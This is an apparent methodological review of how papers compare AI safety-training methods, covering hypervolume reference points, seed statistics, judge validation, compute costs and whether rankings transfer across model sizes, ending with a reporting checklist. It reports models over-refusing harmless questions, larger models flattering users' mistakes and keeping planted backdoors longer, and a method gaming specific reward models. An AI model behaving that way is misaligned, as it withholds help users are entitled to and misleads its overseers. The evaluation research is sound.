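Tran and colleagues cannot have used the reference point they print. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and give the reference point as 1 − 1/n on each axis, which is about 0.917 for their n of 12. Since higher scores are better, the largest possible hypervolume from that point is 0.083 × 0.083, or about 0.007, but the hypervolumes they report range from 0.83 to 1.08.

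A hypervolume above 1 requires a reference point below zero. The cited rule, an earlier version of the one by Ishibuchi and colleagues, places the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores. With the reference point at −1/12 on each axis, the largest possible hypervolume would be 1.17, which is consistent with all the results. The printed formula is therefore probably the version for scores where lower is better, with a minus sign printed by mistake instead of a plus sign. The ranking may well be correct, but readers who used the formula as printed would get different numbers.

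The combined score in *MoMHa* has a similar problem. The formula in the main text multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens. For text classification, this gives about 0.10, but the table lists 0.62. A formula in an appendix includes a factor of 6 that accounts for the difference.

*APEX* publishes every score, scale and reference point, so readers can check its main claim of 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights. Each method contributes only its final model. The hypervolume is then simply the product of the model's four improvements over the reference point. Measured from the starting model, APEX's improvements relative to those of the fixed-weight model are:

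- text accuracy: 0.24 against 0.29, a factor of 0.83
- human preference: 1.31 against 0.90, a factor of 1.46
- image quality: 0.35 against 0.17, a factor of 2.06
- aesthetics: 0.53 against 0.12, a factor of 4.42

Aesthetics accounts for most of the lead, because the fixed-weight model barely improved on that score and its small gain multiplies everything else. With a lower reference point, the same two models look much closer:

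| Reference point | APEX | Fixed weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model's scores | 0.000045 | 0.000004 | 11 |
| Scores from early in training | 0.00089 | 0.00038 | 2.3 |
| Zero on every score | 0.385 | 0.358 | 1.08 |

*APEX* itself uses the second reference point for a different comparison, with ten checkpoints from each run, and finds a ratio of 3.2. It explains that the choice of reference point affects how to interpret hypervolume and gives a reason for each choice. But "10.9 times" mostly reflects how close the reference point is to the weaker model, so the four differences in the list are more informative.

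Measuring hypervolume from the starting model also gives zero to any model that falls below the starting model on even one score. A model trained only for text accuracy had the highest text accuracy of all, 0.92, but its hypervolume was zero because it scored slightly below the starting model on image quality (4.06 against 4.07) and aesthetics (5.32 against 5.39).

Lee and colleagues set the hypervolume reference point at the worst score of any method on each objective, minus 10% of the range, so each method's hypervolume depends on which others were compared. Mukherjee and Tanjim similarly scale token use against their own measurements, and any average above 1,632 tokens, the 95th percentile of everything they measured, counts as zero efficiency.

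This scale penalized DSPy, an automatic prompt-improvement tool that used 2,229 tokens per example on capability tasks. DSPy had the lowest hypervolume of the 15 variants, 0.181, while MoMHa had the highest, 0.481. But when Mukherjee and Tanjim measured the volume covered by each variant alone, DSPy came first with 0.0104 and MoMHa second with 0.0098. DSPy's points are in a region of high accuracy and high token use that no other method reaches. Hypervolume alone doesn't show that a user with a large token budget might prefer DSPy.

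### Tests the papers ran and tests readers can run

Lee and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of hypervolume over five seeds but do not run a statistical test. Readers can run one using the published values.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
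| Rewarded soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 4.464 ± 0.093 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 4.547 ± 0.493 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |

No number in a group of five can be more than two standard deviations from the group's mean, so in the first column MAESTRO's lowest value is at least 10.15 and Bone Soups' highest is at most 9.69. Every MAESTRO result is therefore higher than every Bone Soups result, and an exact rank test gives p = 0.008. The same holds for the other three methods, and a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises each p-value to 0.032. If each seed is a new training run, this is good evidence that MAESTRO has a larger hypervolume.

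MAESTRO leads the other four methods just as clearly in the second column. In the third, its lead over Bone Soups is 0.008, far less than the variation between seeds. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. This is true of the averages, but the third result is effectively a tie. They explain that there was little to gain on that task because its two reward models score answers almost independently, so the objectives barely conflict.

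A larger hypervolume doesn't establish that a curve is better. For humour and helpfulness, the paper describes MAESTRO's plotted curve as comparable to that of Bone Soups, even though MAESTRO's average hypervolume is 27% higher. The claim that MAESTRO matches or exceeds separate training for each priority is supported only by plots, because the table of five-seed results omits separate training. Including it would have taken another 510 GPU-hours for each pair of objectives, more than ten times the GPU time for five MAESTRO runs.

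Mukherjee and Tanjim attach a standard error to almost every result, but their formula makes it too small. They divide the standard deviation between the twelve target models by the square root of the number of answers, about 600, when they should divide it by the square root of the number of models. This correction makes the errors about seven times larger. The score for text classification changes from 0.622 ± 0.009 to 0.622 ± 0.064, which puts the runner-up's 0.565 within one standard error. The printed errors therefore cannot establish a clear difference between the methods, though a paired comparison still could, because all the methods use the same twelve models.

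Only one of the six papers, by Guo and colleagues, reports significance tests, a correction for multiple comparisons and effect sizes, as is usual in evolutionary optimization. Their test of coverage gives p < 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 82.5% and 70.0%, but the test cannot correct for comparing a set of models with a single one. They also find that EvoPref has a higher median score on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, at 75.5% against 75.0% (p < 0.05). With 30 runs, a half-point difference can be statistically significant and still matter little to users.

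### Scores that training did not target

A method can do well on a score because its training or design targeted that score. TSDI makes words such as "Sorry" less likely, and Tran and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of 53 phrases, many of which begin with such words. By this measure, TSDI helped in every training setting. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the gains were smaller, especially for the least helpful models. Some answers no longer opened with an apology but were still unhelpful. Tran and colleagues report both measures and note that phrase matching is closely aligned with their method.

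EvoPref measures honesty on the same 100 questions in every generation and selects models by their answers. Using a fixed set reduces noise in comparisons between models, but a model can also survive because it happens to suit those questions. The final honesty scores would need to be measured on new questions.

MAESTRO trains against reward models, which score answers, and the main results use the same ones. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored all the existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO remained ahead on both datasets they checked. The curve for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the others, which suggests that the method had learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to be more helpful or harmless.

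The second scoring also revealed a flaw in the original measure of harmlessness. When the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?". The original reward model scored these refusals high, while the new one scored them low. Some of the safety shown in the first curves for that dataset was therefore over-refusal. Lee and colleagues treat their other dataset as the cleaner comparison, because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct.

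Mukherjee and Tanjim guard against the same problem by basing half of their safety score on refusing unsafe requests and half on helping with harmless ones, so a harness that refused everything would score only 0.5. They also had a second judge label a sample of 120 answers. The two judges agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.94), and MoMHa led the search for accuracy alone by at least 0.32 on each of the three safety tasks. They then ranked 14 variants using eight formulas for combining the scores. MoMHa came first every time on the tasks written for the study and between first and third on public benchmarks, so its high ranking does not depend on one formula.

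## A procedure for comparing two methods, and what it costs

Researchers who make choices after seeing the scores can favour one method without intending to, so in a fair comparison they settle as much as possible before the first training run. Suppose a team has developed a safety method, New, and wants to show that it beats an established one, Old. The scores in this example are invented.

### Decisions before training

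The first step is to write the claim in one sentence: "On this starting model, New produces more capable models than Old at a safety of at least 0.85." A claim about two finished models, or about whole curves, would need a different experiment.

The team then sets the safety requirement at 0.85, its company's release standard. It also requires that a model refuse at most 10% of harmless requests, so that a method can't pass by refusing everything. The indicator is the capability of the models that meet both requirements. The margin is one percentage point, because the company wouldn't change methods for a smaller gain. The team needs no reference point because it is comparing the methods at a single safety level. For a claim about whole curves, it would use hypervolume as the indicator and fix a reference point such as (0.70, 0.50). It would give a reason for each coordinate, since a different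 point can reverse the ranking.

The plan also has to cover awkward results. The team will rank any run that misses either requirement below every run that meets both. It will claim an advantage only if a rank test gives p below 0.05 and the average lead is at least one point. It will call the methods equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. Any other result counts as undetermined, a verdict borrowed from *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which measures how the effort needed to fix various safety problems grows with model size.

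Canale posted one analysis plan on a public registry before looking at any results, and later reported the one departure from it. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require such preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, though some researchers see little point in it when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper also asks researchers to disclose how many pilot versions they tried.

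Finally, the team gives each method five settings, the same number of training steps and the same number of trial runs. Using three trial runs per method to find a good learning rate would add six runs to the total.

### Choosing a setting on development prompts

The team trains each method once at each of its five settings and scores the ten models on development prompts, which it will not use for the final result. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small development set for this purpose, and that main claims be based on the full benchmark.

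| Setting | New (safety, capability) | Old (safety, capability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | (0.72, 0.68) | (0.70, 0.68) |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.66) | (0.81, 0.65) |
| 3 | (0.89, 0.64) | (0.88, 0.61) |
| 4 | (0.93, 0.59) | (0.92, 0.56) |
| 5 (strongest) | (0.97, 0.50) | (0.91, 0.47) |

On these scores, New's curve is better than Old's in the full sense, because New has a match for every Old model. But each model's scores come from a single run, and several of the leads are only one or two points.

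Under the plan, the team chooses the most capable setting with a development safety of at least 0.88. The extra three points allow for fresh runs being less safe. The team chooses setting 3 for both methods.

### Fresh runs and the verdict

The team now trains five new models at each chosen setting and leaves the original runs out of the result. It also checks that changing the seed changes the model. Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that part of the training software had been ignoring the seed. Three runs of the preference-training method DPO had all scored exactly 51.18% on a mathematics test. After Li fixed the error, three new runs averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

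The team scores the new models on held-out prompts. Any jailbreaks in the safety test should be of different kinds from those in the training data, as Canale recommends. People then label a sample of answers to check the judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this for 200 answers and found that the judge agreed with the human labels on 93%. The team reports the judge's errors separately for New and Old, because they may differ between the two.

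| Fresh run | New (safety, capability) | Old (safety, capability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.63) | (0.88, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.63) | (0.86, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.88, 0.64) | (0.89, 0.58) |
| 4 | (0.84, 0.65) | (0.87, 0.60) |
| 5 | (0.89, 0.64) | (0.86, 0.59) |

All ten models stay within the limit on over-refusal. New's average capability is 4.2 points higher than Old's, and every New model is more capable than every Old one. But New's fourth run fails the safety requirement, so it ranks last. New then wins 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives p = 0.15, and the verdict is undetermined.

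With a requirement of 0.84, New would have won all 25 pairs, with p = 0.008. A team that could still choose its requirement after seeing the scores would be tempted to choose 0.84. Publishing all the scores lets readers with a different requirement draw their own conclusions. The team can't keep adding runs until the result becomes significant, but it can register a second comparison with a slightly stronger setting for New.

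To compare whole curves, the team doesn't need to choose a setting. It trains all five settings in each of five replicates, uses the development prompts to decide which models belong on each replicate's curve, and calculates hypervolume from the held-out scores. It then tests the difference in hypervolume between the two methods at the registered reference point and publishes a map showing which method leads, and by how much, at all the other reference points.

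### What each claim costs

The cost depends mainly on the length of each run. Li trained about 240 models of up to 7 billion parameters in about 235 GPU-hours, or about one GPU-hour each, for roughly $705. The eleven separately trained models in Lee and colleagues' comparison took 102 GPU-hours, or about nine each. The table uses Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour for both.

| Claim | Training runs | Cost with short runs | Cost with longer runs |
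|---|---|---|---|
| One released model beats another | 0 | none | none |
| One method is better at a required safety level | 20 | $60 | $560 |
| One method gives a better curve by a chosen indicator | 50 | $150 | $1,400 |

A university group can manage fifty runs. Kumar and colleagues compared five training methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 45 runs, all on a single GPU. They ran each method only at its standard settings, so the experiment shows which method was safer at those settings but gives no trade-off curves. Almost the same number of runs would have been enough for a full comparison of two curves on one starting model.

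Testing can take more compute than training. With the GCG attack at its default settings, attacking 50 models with 313 prompts each takes about 4 billion model runs. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, takes up to 60,000 runs per prompt. They also show that GCG can succeed often with far fewer steps than the default. A team can choose training settings using an attack that needs little compute and run the more demanding attack only on the ten final models, but the chosen settings may produce models that resist only the first attack.

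Comparing two released models requires no training. Detecting a four-point difference between scores near 90% takes only about 800 prompts per model on each axis. However, this comparison can't support a claim about training methods, because the models also differ in data, size and developer.

The 20-run design supports a claim at one safety level and gives no information about the others. It can also miss a method's best setting because that setting lies between two of the five tested, or because the single run at the best setting scored poorly by chance.

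The 50-run design can show that one method has a larger average hypervolume from a stated reference point, but not that the method is at least as good at every pair of targets. With five replicates, it will often fail to detect a difference smaller than about two standard deviations.

Neither training design supports a claim about other starting models. Ishibuchi and colleagues found that evolutionary algorithms ranked very differently on new test problems than on the two collections that most papers used. Safety training results can depend as much on the starting model. Kumar and colleagues' new method reduced harmful answers by 8.2 points on Llama, 24.8 on Qwen and 7.7 on Yi. Each additional starting model requires 20 or 50 more runs.

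### When the model is too large to retrain

A comparison of safety methods repeats only the safety training, which starts from a finished model, so it doesn't require training the largest models from scratch 50 times. Training just one takes tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026). For the largest models, even repeating the safety training may be too expensive.

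Some designs need less computing time, but König and colleagues argue that each one replaces that time with an assumption, sometimes an untestable one. For example, researchers who use small models assume that the methods would rank the same on large ones, which they can test only by experimenting on larger models.

### Do rankings carry over from small models to large ones?

Two studies from 2026 compared safety methods at several model sizes, and in each, one method did better at every size. Kumar and colleagues compared standard DPO with their own version, which presents the training examples in order of difficulty. Their version reduced harmful answers by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections about safety to the pretraining text. At four sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, this left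 the model less vulnerable to attacks than safety training after pretraining did.

In these studies, the method that won on small models also won on larger ones, but the size of its lead changed. Kumar and colleagues used one seed at each size. In their main experiment, the standard deviation between seeds for standard DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 5 to 10 points. If the smallest model varies even half as much, a lead of 1.6 points there would look like noise, and a team that tested only that size might have abandoned a method that works well on larger models. In *Beyond Safe Data*, later safety training improved quickly with model size on a related task, recognising unsafe text, but never caught up with the leading method. Both studies compared safety scores across sizes, which is weaker evidence than comparing whole trade-off curves.

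Li found a reversal in mathematics training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, for supervised fine-tuning (training on correct answers), DPO and SimPO (a simpler variant of DPO).

| Model size (parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
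| 7 billion | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at the largest. A researcher who had tested only the smaller three would have confidently expected the wrong ranking at the largest. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, which required answers in an exact format. With more lenient scoring, SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to less than one. Even so, SimPO had been about 16 points behind at 1.5 billion. Safety rankings could also reverse with model size if a judge reacts to the style of an answer and larger models pick up that style more easily.

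How researchers train the small models also affects how well the results carry over to large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) trained more than 20,000 models to test whether small models rank sets of training data as large ones do. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicts that rankings will reverse more often between small and large models when scores are close or noisy, so a narrow win on a small model is weak evidence that the same method will win on a large one.

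*aiXamine* (2026) suggests that models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. The effect of size also differs between risks. In the studies that Canale reviews, larger models agreed more readily with users' mistaken opinions and kept planted backdoors longer, but models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. A ranking of methods based on small models may therefore hold in larger ones for jailbreaks but not for deception.

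The small model should at least belong to the same family as the large one. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), the effect of DPO safety training depended more on model family than on size. After 1,000 training examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than a Qwen model with 72 billion.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that safety interventions found in small models reliably transfer to much larger ones. Its main evidence comes from steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activity. Researchers found these vectors in models of up to 1 billion parameters and translated them for larger models, where their performance was usually within 5% to 10% of that of vectors found directly in the larger models. This shows that a single intervention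 can transfer, but it doesn't test whether the better of two training methods in small models is still better in larger ones.

A reasonable compromise is to run the full comparison on a small model and then check the result at the intended size. The check takes eight large runs, because a significant result requires at least four fresh runs of each method. The best setting may also change with size, and finding it again would take more large runs.

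### Curves from fewer runs

Merged models, such as rewarded soups, can replace part of a sweep. If a team trains only the weakest and strongest settings and merges them to fill in the rest, five replicates of two methods take 20 training runs instead of 50.

Merged models don't always match directly trained ones. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models at several weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness, and tried to reach five new weightings by merging the two nearest models. In five of ten comparisons, the merged model's score differed significantly from that of a model trained directly for the weighting. The gap in helpfulness was largest when helpfulness had 90% of the weight. All the models had a single seed, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

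Merging worked better in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write code under stricter or looser speed tests. At both 7 and 32 billion parameters, mixing two models reproduced the trade-off that otherwise took a set of training runs to produce. The two models started from the same checkpoint and differed only in how strict their speed tests were. But every mixture performed poorly in *LEMUR* (2026), which merged two controllers for a simulated running animal.

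Before relying on merged models, a team should train models directly at one or two intermediate settings for each method and compare them with the merged versions. If merging works well for New and badly for Old, the comparison will favour New for a reason unrelated to safety training. The claim should also mention the merging step, because it applies only to training combined with merging.

### Shared sweeps and narrower claims

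Teams could save training runs by publishing their sweeps. If someone released five replicates of Old at each of five settings, a team with a new method would need 25 runs instead of 50. With only three replicates per setting, or 15 runs, it could still reach p = 0.036. The release has to include the models themselves, since scores from another team's judge and chat template aren't comparable.

Canale analyzed a public sweep without any new training. Another team had trained text classifiers of eight sizes to resist attacks and published the results of every run. From these, Canale calculated that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). But the original team changed the training recipe with model size and used the same attack for training and testing, and a later user can't correct such choices. Also, once many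 teams have tuned their methods to beat a public sweep, its test prompts are no longer unseen.

Comparing released models from different developers takes even fewer resources, but their training differs in many ways. König and colleagues cite newer models that score higher for the same computing time. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data that increasingly resembles the tests.

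The last option is to make a narrower claim. A company that trains a large model once can report that the new model is safer than the previous one and at most two points less capable. This requires only enough prompts and a checked judge, and it may be all the company's customers need to know. But other developers can't tell from it whether the same training method would work for them, so a paper that proposes a method for others to use needs repeated runs on at least one scale of model.

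### Reporting checklist

Before training:

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the starting model it covers.
2. Give the lowest acceptable safety and the limit on over-refusal, with reasons.
3. Name the main indicator. For hypervolume, give the reference point and the scale of each axis.
4. Give the smallest difference that matters and the rule for each verdict, including "undetermined".
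5. Link to the registered plan, and list all pilot runs and any departures from the plan.

Training:

6. For each method, give the settings, training steps, trial runs and total GPU-hours.
7. Give the number of replicates, say which training stages each seed repeats, and confirm that different seeds produce different models.
8. Say which points share a training run, a reward model or merged parameters.

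Scoring:

9. Give the number of development and held-out prompts, and describe any overlap with the training data.
10. Describe the attacks, attempts per prompt, chat template, system prompt and sampling temperature.
11. Report the judge's errors against human labels for each method, and repeat the main result with a second judge.

Results:

12. Publish the safety, capability and over-refusal scores of every run, including failed and dominated ones.
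13. Report the difference with a confidence interval, the test, the units it relabels and the number of tests performed.
14. Show how the verdict changes with the required safety level or the reference point.
15. Name the safety levels, model sizes and model families that the claim does not cover.
16. Release the individual answers and, where it is safe to do so, the trained models.
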